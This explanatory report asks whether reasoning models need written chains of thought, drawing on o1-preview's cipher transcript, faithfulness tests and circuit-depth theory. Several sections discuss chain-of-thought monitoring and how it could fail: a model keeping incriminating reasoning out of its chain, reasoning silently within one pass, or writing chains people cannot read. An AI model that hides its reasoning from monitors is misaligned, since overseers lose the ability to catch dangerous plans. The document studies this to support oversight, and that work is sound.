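# Do reasoning models need to write out their reasoning? Evidence from ciphers and puzzles

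## What it means to say that a model needs written reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models do much better on hard problems than earlier models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, while o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74%. These scores alone do not show how much the chain of thought contributed, because GPT-4o could also write out steps and o1 had been trained differently.

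Whether a reasoning model needs its chain of thought depends on the model, the task and what "need" means. The task matters a great deal. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, quickly fell to random guessing on several kinds of problem. It could still score almost perfectly when it had to find the largest item in a list or check whether two sequences matched. To define "need", we first have to look at how a language model produces text.

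### How a model produces text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To produce the next token, the model turns every token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from earlier positions in the text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next pass.

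Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, because information only moves upward within a pass, and a result from the top layer at one position cannot reach the bottom layers at the next. If the model writes the result as a token, the token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and the model can build on it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain as working memory.

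Some recent designs deepen the single pass by running the same layers more than once. Raschka, in a September 2026 explainer on these "looped" models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its input through 22 layers twice. This makes the pass equivalent to 44 layers, but its depth is still limited.

Writing out steps lets a model split a calculation into smaller ones. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* (2024) gives the example of 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. If the model must answer immediately, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass. If it works step by step, it writes 2+5=7, then 7+4=11, then 11+5=16, and so on until it reaches 6. Each step is one small calculation that uses the previous total. Writing the steps is a strict requirement, rather than a convenience, when the problem has more dependent steps than the model can do in one pass,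 a number that has a theoretical limit.

### From prompted chains to trained ones

At first, researchers got chains of thought by asking for them. A precursor to this approach, by Nye and colleagues, had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then put a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps, into the prompt. Eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Researchers soon found that an instruction like "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

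Those models had learned by imitating text, and their long chains of reasoning tended to go wrong. Understanding AI calculates that a model that makes errors on 2% of its steps completes fifty steps without an error only about 36% of the time. With o1, announced on 12 September 2024, OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result and lets it discover what kind of reasoning leads there. OpenAI reported that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes and to try another approach when one failed. The company's newer models follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can write a long internal chain before it responds.

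In this report, "visible" reasoning means reasoning that a model writes out as tokens, whether or not a user ever sees them. Its opposite is computation that stays inside the model's layers and is not written out. The word "internal" can mislead because it could also describe written reasoning that is hidden from users. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. It published only a few full chains, including one in which o1-preview decodes a cipher. The hidden chains still count as visible reasoning because o1 wrote them token by token and read them back.

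### Three things a model might need

Suppose a model fails a puzzle when it has to answer immediately but solves it when it can write out its reasoning first. That result is consistent with three different claims.

- The model needs extra tokens. It would solve the puzzle just as well after writing a row of dots.
- The tokens must carry intermediate results. Dots would not help, but the bare numbers 7, 11, 16 would.
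- The tokens must be in human language. The model succeeds when it writes "the total is now 16" and fails when it has to put the same fact in a private code.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weak claim is easy to mistake for evidence for a strong one. If a model's performance collapses without its chain, the model needs something the chain supplies, but that may have little to do with English. In the claim about bare extra tokens, the dots contain nothing for the model to read back, but they give it more positions to compute at. He and colleagues note that this computation happens in parallel within one pass, so it can help with a problem that splits into parallel parts but cannot lengthen a sequence of dependent steps.

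### The basic tests

Most experiments on the question use a few tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) brought together in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran the tests mainly on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

The simplest test is to have the model answer with and without a written chain of reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with a chain. On an easy set of school science questions, it was 96% either way. If a model succeeds without the chain, it did not need the chain for that question. A failure is harder to interpret because it does not show which property of the chain the model lacked.

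Another test is to cut the chain short and have the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing well before the end of the chain, the rest is probably post-hoc reasoning, written after the model has in effect settled on an answer. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on three easier sets. The chain can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it changed answers more often than on any other set except AQuA, but accuracy rose by about one point.

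This test has another problem with long modern chains, because much of what it measures is the point at which the chain states an answer the model can copy. On problems from the 2024 AIME, He and colleagues cut the chains of Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. With a quarter, a half and three quarters of the chain left, the model got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right, but the remaining text already stated an answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases.

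Researchers can also corrupt the chain. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the model is using what it wrote. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a chain, accuracy barely changed, but shuffling the tokens lowered it to the level of an empty chain, even though at least a third of the scrambled chains still contained the answer string. The drop may mean that the model couldn't find the answer among the shuffled tokens, so it is weak evidence about how the model got the answer in the first place. Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased the chain and found that accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its exact wording, but it doesn't test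 whether the model needs words at all.

Finally, researchers can replace the chain with filler, meaning tokens that carry no information about the problem. If accuracy holds up, the content of the chain was not needed. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from rows of dots on any of their eight sets. In a study by He and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B dropped 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME when filler replaced its finished chain. Yet *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that much larger recent models carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences, and its method recovers the intermediate values from the numbers inside the model. A negative result with filler therefore applies only to the model and task tested. The content may be essential, the model may never have learned to use empty tokens, or a page of dots may be so unlike the model's training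 text that it disrupts its answers. Lanham and colleagues suspected this last explanation when accuracy dipped slightly on two of their sets.

### Needed by this model, or needed at all

All of these tests measure one model on one set of questions. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count a chain of thought as necessary when the model, forced to answer without one, gives the target answer with a probability below 1%. This definition is usable, but it covers only the model and questions tested. The claim that a task requires written steps in principle is much stronger and needs a proof, because it means that no model of the same general design could do the task without them, whatever its training.

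A model may need a chain of written reasoning even when the problem can be solved without one, as an experiment by He and colleagues shows. The task is to work out where a pointer on a dial with 60 positions ends up after a list of moves. The moves add together, so one forward pass can be enough, and small four-layer models that the researchers trained on this problem solved lists of 128 moves with no chain. The researchers also gave the problem in words, with a table listing the effect of every move, to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, none of these got more than 3% right on lists of 4 to 16 moves, where blind guessing gets 1.7%. A need like theirs could disappear with the next model or a different round of training.

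### Necessity and faithfulness

People often ask whether a chain of thought is "real", which conflates two properties, necessity and faithfulness. A chain is necessary if the model could not have reached the answer without it. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

A chain can be necessary and still omit a factor that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues gave models difficult medical cases and compared their answers with and without particular facts about the patient. Among correct answers for which the chain was necessary, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and the chains almost never mentioned its influence. For example, a model might need the chain to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account within a single pass without mentioning it.

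Conversely, a model may have memorized the answer to a sum and still write out accurate working, and Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. This makes removal tests a poor gauge of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one more faithful than the other by an outside criterion, and removing the chain changed the more faithful model's answers less. Researchers still use such tests to score faithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), one measure rates a chain as faithful if the answer changes when three dots replace it. This detects whether the answer depends on the chain, so it is better called a measure of dependence.

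### Why the answer matters

There are three competing views of what a model's written reasoning is for. The first is that the model does its computation through the written steps, because hard problems need many dependent steps and the model has to store the intermediate results. The second is that larger models need written steps less, because they can do more computation in each forward pass. The third is that models need to write tokens, but not in human language, and use English only because of how they were trained.

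Whether models need written reasoning matters most to people who check on models by reading their chains of thought. The practice works fairly well today. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reading the chain might work. Some tasks force a model to reason in writing, and models tend to do so even when nothing forces them. The first reason is sturdier, because a tendency can fade or a model can learn to override it. But it protects against a dangerous plan only if the plan takes more reasoning than the model can do silently and people can read what the model writes. If larger models need written steps less, fewer plans will have to appear in the chain. If models don't need human language for their written reasoning, they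 could keep writing it out in a form people can't read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a chain doesn't help a monitor at all if it adds no information beyond the prompt.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths without writing out its reasoning, and called this extremely concerning, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Both men had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked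 developers to track how well their models' reasoning can be monitored.

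## How o1-preview decoded a cipher in its published chain of thought

The cipher is one of eight problems for which OpenAI published a full chain of thought when it launched o1. The chain comes from o1-preview, an early version released that day. OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), the Swedish edition of the launch post, prints the whole chain in English, including the wrong turns, so readers can follow what the model wrote at each point and consider how much writing out the reasoning helped.

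OpenAI gave the model one solved example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step". The model then had to decode "oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz". OpenAI did not tell it the rule, which is to split each word into pairs of letters, number the letters by their place in the alphabet and take the average of each pair. The first word of the example works like this:

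| Pair | Places in the alphabet | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| oy | 15 and 25 | 20 | T |
| fj | 6 and 10 | 8 | H |
| dn | 4 and 14 | 9 | I |
| is | 9 and 19 | 14 | N |
| dr | 4 and 18 | 11 | K |

Several pairs can stand for the same letter. T is "oy" in the example's first word, "qw" in its second and "nz" in its fourth. Of the message's 27 pairs, 19 do not occur in the example, so a model can't decode the message just by looking up its pairs there. Ten of those 19 stand for R, A or W, which "Think step by step" does not contain.

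### How the model found the rule

o1-preview started by counting letters. It wrote that "Think step by step" has 18 letters without the spaces (18 is the figure with the spaces) and then got 15 when it counted word by word. The cipher text has 30. The ratio was the same in every word: 10 letters against 5, 8 against 4, 4 against 2 and 8 against 4. So the model looked for a way to get one letter out of two.

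o1-preview tried taking every other letter, which turned the first word into "ofdid". Then it tried treating each pair of cipher letters as one letter of the plain text. That narrowed the problem to how O and Y could make T.

The model turned the letters into numbers: O is 15, Y is 25 and T is 20. Adding O and Y gives 40, subtracting gives 10, and adding them and wrapping around the end of the alphabet gives 14, which is N. None of these gave T. The model also tentatively suggested that the first word might be an anagram of "Thinkfiles". The sum of 40 was twice the number it needed, but the model didn't remark on this. It found the rule by comparing each letter with T. It wrote that O is five places before T and Y five places after, and a few lines later proposed the average.

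The model then checked the rule on the rest of the word. At "dn" it got 9, the correct number for I, but wrote that this seemed to be off by one before correcting itself. It then checked the example's other three words, and the rule fitted all 15 pairs. The first pair had suggested the rule, so the other 14 tested it, and a wrong rule would almost certainly have failed at least one.

### The miscounted last word

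The model decoded the first five words of the message without trouble. It took the pairs one at a time, wrote out each sum and average, and got "THERE ARE THREE RS IN". But it had made a mistake before it started decoding, when it listed the length of every word. It counted 22 letters, or 11 pairs, in the last word, "mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz", which has only 20 letters.

The model's first list of ten pairs for this word was correct, and averaging them would have given the answer. Instead, the model wrote that it had missed some letters and made a new list, which ended in "lx", "xx" and a lone "z" and included an X that is not in the cipher. It counted 21 letters, repeated that there were 22, and spent roughly a hundred lines trying to make the numbers agree. It suggested that the Z was left over, that two pairs overlapped, and that it had copied the word wrongly. Finally, it wrote the letters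 in a column and numbered them from 1 for M to 20 for Z. It then averaged the ten pairs and got "STRAWBERRY".

Counting letters is hard for language models because they read tokens, not single letters. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) reports that models count the letters in a word poorly, and often do much worse on gibberish than on real words. The study takes this as evidence that models learn word lengths from text that mentions them. They have no such text to learn from for a made-up string like "mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz".

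o1-preview had already written the letters out separately, with spaces between them, and had still put the total at 22. What helped was the running number, because each line then needed only the number before it plus one. The method isn't foolproof. In a case printed in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), o1 had to count the A's in a string of 30 to 40 letters. It numbered them one by one and reached 27, when there were 26.

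The published transcript is a single, unaltered run, so it can't settle whether the model worked from what it had written. The model abandoned a correct list and added a letter, apparently to match a number it had put down earlier, which looks like good evidence that it did. But it may have miscounted the word in the same way each time it looked, and would then have kept producing 22 whatever the chain already contained. An experimenter could separate these explanations by correcting the first "22" to "20" and letting the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did the reverse when they inserted mistakes.

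The model didn't need the total to split a word into pairs, because it could take two letters at a time from the left.

*O1 Replication Journey* (2024), an early attempt to reproduce o1's methods, measured the cipher transcript at 8,915 tokens over 668 lines. The word "Alternatively" appears 21 times and "Wait" 13 times. Of OpenAI's eight published examples, only the maths problem has a longer chain, at 18,751 tokens, while the chain for a reading-comprehension question has 757. The paper concludes that harder problems involve more reasoning steps. That may be true as a trend, but a chain's length is a poor measure of how much writing a problem requires. The model spent a good part of the cipher chain on a miscount, and in its final answer it set out the whole decoding again in 27 short calculations.

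### Finding a rule and applying it

Decoding the message involved two jobs, and they make very different demands on a model.

The model searched for the rule through a series of attempts, each drawing on the ones before. It had no basis for pairing letters until it had compared the lengths of the words, and it could not test how O and Y make T until it had settled on pairs. When the sum and the difference failed, it calculated how far each letter was from T, which led to the average. Computation made of dependent steps like these is called serial computation, and a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of it.

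The transcript shows how o1-preview found the rule on this occasion, but another model could find it with far less writing. The sum, the difference and the average make a short list of candidates, and a model might be able to try them all at once inside a single pass. It might also recognise the pattern from similar puzzles in its training text.

Applying the rule is different because each pair can be decoded independently. The model can get S from "my" without knowing that "nz" gives T. For each pair, it picks out the two letters, turns them into numbers, adds them, halves the sum, and turns the result back into a letter. A longer message requires more of these short calculations but doesn't make any of them longer, so in principle a model could do all 27 in parallel. Even a model that answers without reasoning first doesn't need to decode the whole message at once, because it writes the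 answer over several forward passes and needs only part of it ready for each.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that helps to separate the two jobs. One of its nine ciphers is a simpler imitation of OpenAI's puzzle. It replaces each letter with its two neighbours in the alphabet, so E becomes "df", and doubles A and Z, which have only one neighbour. The researchers encoded 262 texts this way, gave each model three solved examples, told it to think step by step, and counted an answer as correct only if every character matched. OpenAI's o1 got 50% right and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained as a reasoning model, got 5%, and two versions of GPT-4o got 0% and 0.25%. Training for reasoning did not guarantee a good score, since o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, got only 3%.

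Some failures came from mistakes in applying the rule rather than finding it. o1 correctly decoded 62% of the shorter texts, which averaged about 70 characters, but 42% of the longer ones, which averaged about 180. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 36% to 15%. Every prompt had three solved examples, so the rule should have been about as easy to find in both groups, but longer texts gave the models more chances to make errors.

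Li and colleagues also scored how close each output was to the correct text, with 1 for a perfect match. On this cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never got a whole text right, but it averaged 0.79, well above GPT-4o's score of about 0.43. It had probably worked out the rule in many cases and then made mistakes applying it.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues told the models how each cipher worked. This raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by an average of 31.8 percentage points across the ciphers, so finding the rule had been a large part of its difficulty. The gain was 14.5 points for o1-mini and only 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that ordinary chat models rely on surface patterns, while reasoning models are better at structured inference once they have guidance. A simpler explanation for Claude's small gain is that it often seems to have had the rule already, and so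 had less to gain. Without any hint, its outputs averaged 0.93 for closeness across the nine ciphers.

The results in *CipherBank* help show which job was hard for which model. Because all the models wrote out their steps, the results don't show how well any of them would do either job without writing.

### What the comparison with GPT-4o leaves open

Alongside o1-preview's solution, OpenAI published a failed attempt by GPT-4o at the same puzzle. GPT-4o also wrote out steps, so the pair does not compare reasoning with no reasoning. It restated the example, noted that the pattern involved selecting or transforming letters, split the message into six groups at the spaces, and asked the user for the decoding rules. It never proposed a rule and tested it.

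Both models wrote a chain of thought, but o1-preview's was much longer and contained guesses, checks and corrections that GPT-4o's lacked. *ZebraLogic* (2025) found a similar difference in length on logic puzzles, where o1-preview produced an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens and GPT-4o wrote 544 tokens of reasoning.

OpenAI's launch figures have the same limitation. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview, the model that solved the cipher, scored 44.6%, according to an appendix to OpenAI's post. That is between the main text's figures of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1. (The appendix gives GPT-4o 9.3%.) Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. These gains came from extra attempts, which is another reason not to treat a headline score as a measure of what the chain does.

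The launch scores also don't separate the effect of o1's chain of thought from the effect of its training. The training may have improved what the model could do in a single forward pass, in which case o1 would have beaten GPT-4o by some margin even without a chain.

One of OpenAI's charts shows o1's AIME accuracy rising as OpenAI let it think for longer. This is better evidence that the extra reasoning helped, because the model is the same throughout. But thinking time is on a logarithmic scale, which has no zero, so the chart doesn't show how o1 does without a chain of thought. It also doesn't show whether o1 gained from the content of the extra text or just from having more tokens.

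The cipher is also limited as evidence because OpenAI picked it. A company launching a product will naturally show a puzzle that its new model solved and the older model didn't, and the post does not give o1-preview's success rate on puzzles of this type. The 50% that o1 scored in *CipherBank* gives some idea of that rate, although those texts were longer and the rule was easier.

### What a proper test would need

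No one appears to have published the obvious follow-up test, which is to give the same puzzle to a model with its reasoning switched on and then off. The only public rerun seems to be an informal one that a user described on Google's developer forum in *"THERE ARE THREE R'S IN STRAWBERRY" and.. 0827. not o1*. The user wrote a general prompt that told models to think at length but gave no hints about ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a standard version of Gemini 1.5 Pro all gave up early. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predates o1, found the rule and decoded the message as far as "there are three rs in st". It then made an error in the last word, where o1-preview also had trouble, and looked for other rules until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. It finished after the user pointed to the part with the error and told it to work rigorously.

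The user described this success as unlikely to recur, so it is only an anecdote. It suggests that a model without o1's particular training could find the rule if it wrote enough. It isn't evidence of what a model could do without writing anything, because the user's only method was to get the model to write more.

If a current model solves the original puzzle, the result is hard to interpret. The puzzle's message is a joke about earlier GPT models, which were notorious for failing to count the R's in "strawberry", as a Chinese-language essay on o1, *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (2024), recounts. The essay reprinted the puzzle on 23 September 2024, eleven days after the launch. Later models may well have seen the puzzle and its solution in training, so one that answers at once could be remembering it. Outsiders can no longer test the original model, because OpenAI has retired o1-preview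 from its API.

A proper test would therefore need many new puzzles. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compiled a new set of coded messages and asked models to decode each one without telling them which cipher it used. The test should also vary the cipher's rule, because new messages are not enough if the cipher is familiar. When *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) asked six models about the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, all six could explain it. Four used a shift of three as their example, which suggests that this shift is especially common in their training text.

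The messages should also be hard to guess. A model that has decoded "STRAWB" can guess the rest without calculating the remaining letters. Li and colleagues saw models do something similar, substituting synonyms for words they should have decoded letter by letter. When the researchers added irregular spellings and punctuation to easily predicted texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. Random strings of letters would give models no context to guess from.

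The tester also has to check that the model wrote no reasoning, because a reasoning model told to give only the answer can still write a hidden chain first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a study of o1-preview, notes that users could see how many tokens the hidden chain contained. A count of zero would confirm that the model had answered without one. Some experiments on shift ciphers, including some on o1, have parts of this design.

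The most informative test would give the same model every puzzle with and without the rule, and with reasoning on and off in each case. If the model needs written steps to search for the rule, turning reasoning off should hurt its performance most when the rule is left out. With the rule stated, a capable model might decode nearly as well without written steps, because each pair can be decoded independently. If it failed there too, the tester could give it a single pair. Failure on that pair would mean that the model can't do even that short calculation without written steps, while success would suggest that it has trouble splitting up longer words or handling many pairs at once.

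## The view that the written steps carry the computation

When o1-preview worked out the cipher's rule, each attempt built on the previous ones. On one view, models write out their reasoning because hard tasks need many steps that depend on earlier ones, and a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of them. Korbak and colleagues summarize the claim as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

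In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues make a similar case for machine learning in general. They point out that reinforcement learning stalled until researchers added planning, and that language models stalled on hard maths until they wrote intermediate steps. They argue that both remedies worked by adding more sequential computation.

### How many steps fit in one pass

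Each layer of a model works on what the layer below produced. If we count whatever one layer can do as one step, a model with L layers can do at most about L dependent steps in a single pass. A model that writes T tokens before its answer runs T + 1 passes, and each pass can continue from the result that the last one wrote down. The limit then rises to about

L × (T + 1).

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives essentially the same count. A model with L layers that writes T tokens goes through about T × L layers in sequence, each depending on the one before. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) applies the same relation in reverse, estimating that a task with D dependent steps needs about D/L extra tokens. The tokens in that paper hold the model's internal numbers instead of words, so they can carry a lot of intermediate work from one pass to the next. A written token holds much less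 information, so D/L is a minimum for ordinary chains of thought.

Suppose a prompt contains a table in which every row gives the number of another row. The model has to start at row 17, go to the row listed there, and continue for 200 lookups. It has 80 layers and can do one lookup per layer. Without a chain of thought, it can do only 80 lookups and has to guess the rest. With a chain of thought, it can write down the row it reached after 80 lookups, continue from there to lookup 160 in a second pass, write that row down too, and finish in a third pass. Two written tokens are enough because three passes allow up to 240 lookups.

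However, the model doesn't have to follow the table in this example one row at a time. Suppose each row points to a row further up, which the model can read back to. The first layer can combine every row with the row it points to, which gives the result of two lookups from each row. The next layer can do the same with those two-step destinations, which gives the result of four lookups. The distance doubles with each layer, so eight layers are enough for 200 lookups, and an 80-layer model could in principle answer without writing anything.

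*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens to follow k chained lookups of this sort, unless the model is extremely wide. Deeper models can use the doubling method, which requires a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of k.

So a problem can require far fewer dependent steps than the obvious method takes. The dial puzzle that He and colleagues used also has a shortcut, because its moves add together. The argument for written steps is strongest for problems with no known shortcut. One example is iterated squaring, where you square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some p, and repeat n times. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable choices of p, nobody can do this much faster than one squaring at a time, even with a huge number of processors. The doubling method doesn't help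 because it would need a table with a row for every possible remainder.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists describe these limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates through which information flows one way. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. The size is the total number of gates. Three classes of problem matter here:

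- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, using AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the size of the circuit can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- TC⁰ is the same except that it also allows majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible.
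- P contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers process all the positions in a text in parallel. Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that the benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length, n. The table shows the current results, as summarised in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

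| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a chain of about log n tokens adds nothing. For an input of a million tokens, such a chain has about 20 tokens. If each token can take one of two values, there are only about a million possible chains, and a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it.

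Longer chains help because they can record a computation as it happens. In the proof by Merrill and Sabharwal, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the tape's contents from these tokens. It adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

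Li, Liu and colleagues use a simpler construction, in which each written token gives the output of one gate in a circuit. To produce the next token, the model retrieves the values of the next gate's inputs from earlier tokens and combines them. They describe writing the token back into the input as resetting its depth to zero. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep.

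The same paper also gives a problem that probably requires a chain. The input is a list of ways to rearrange five objects, and the task is to find their final order. A chain as long as the input is enough, because the model can write down the order after each rearrangement. Without a chain, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for inputs of every length, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. NC¹ is a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

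To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the rearrangement problem. Models with a chain solved it well, while those without one mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. A chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers gave other models the correct intermediate results as training targets but did not let them write the results down and read them back. These models did not solve the task well either, which is good evidence that reading back the results mattered, not just the extra information during training.

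The theorems assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the input can grow without limit. Most of them also let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the input, just enough to keep track of positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that chains help also uses a slightly altered way of rescaling the model's internal numbers and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier positions. All these proofs show only that suitable settings for a model exist, and training may not find them.

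The claim that some problems need a chain also depends on a conjecture, because no one has proved that P contains anything outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. The conjecture isn't needed if the precision stays fixed as the input grows. Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with no chain can then solve only problems in AC⁰, which provably excludes some simple problems, such as whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

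### Why a particular puzzle may still fit

These theorems are hard to apply to real models mainly because they concern problems that grow without limit. A puzzle has a fixed size, and a model may have enough layers to solve it without a chain. For example, a theorem by Li, Liu and colleagues about fixed precision implies that transformers without a chain eventually fail at modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder). Yet the models in their experiments learned to do it without a chain. The researchers explain that the sequences were short enough for the models' fixed precision to behave like precision that grows with length.

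The classes are also too coarse to describe the 80-layer example. Any fixed depth counts as TC⁰, so a model with 80 layers is in the same class as one with 240, and writing two tokens doesn't change the class. But if a task takes 200 dependent steps and has no shortcut, those two tokens could determine whether a real 80-layer model succeeds.

The theorems also don't apply to the OpenAI cipher, because a model could in principle decode its 27 pairs in parallel. If a model failed without a written chain of thought, that would be evidence about its training or how many layers it uses for each step, not an example of the limit the theorems prove.

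The theorems also require a correct answer for every possible input, while a model can often do well on a test by getting typical cases right. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to connect these worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models.

### Measuring the depth of real models

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to measure how much an actual model can compute without writing out its steps. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable steps are the tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

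To calculate depth, the authors break the pass down into operations that take at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so the authors calculate upper bounds.

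For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth range from 4,490 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text has even less effect, adding only 20 to the largest model's bound.

Researchers at Redwood Research later proposed a variant of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, where d is the number of values it keeps at each position and S is the length of the text:

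depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With the logarithms rounded up, the measure gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880, for a model with 80 layers, 8,192 values at each position and a text of 131,072 tokens. These are elementary operations such as adding two numbers, not steps of reasoning, and a single table lookup could use up a whole layer of them. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether one of them can solve a given puzzle without writing out its reasoning.

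The comparisons suggest that silent depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that it closely follows the number of layers and has changed little in open models in recent years. No open reasoning model exceeds 17,000 on their measure. Developers have increased total sequential computation mostly by letting models write more. OpenAI doesn't publish the design of its models, but Pachocki has said that its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

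This matters for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that a step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time, including a general form of planning. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Such a model would have to write down at least part of any complicated plan.

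The results depend heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing either whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text or whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the second test so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts. As a result, their measure still counts a chain as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

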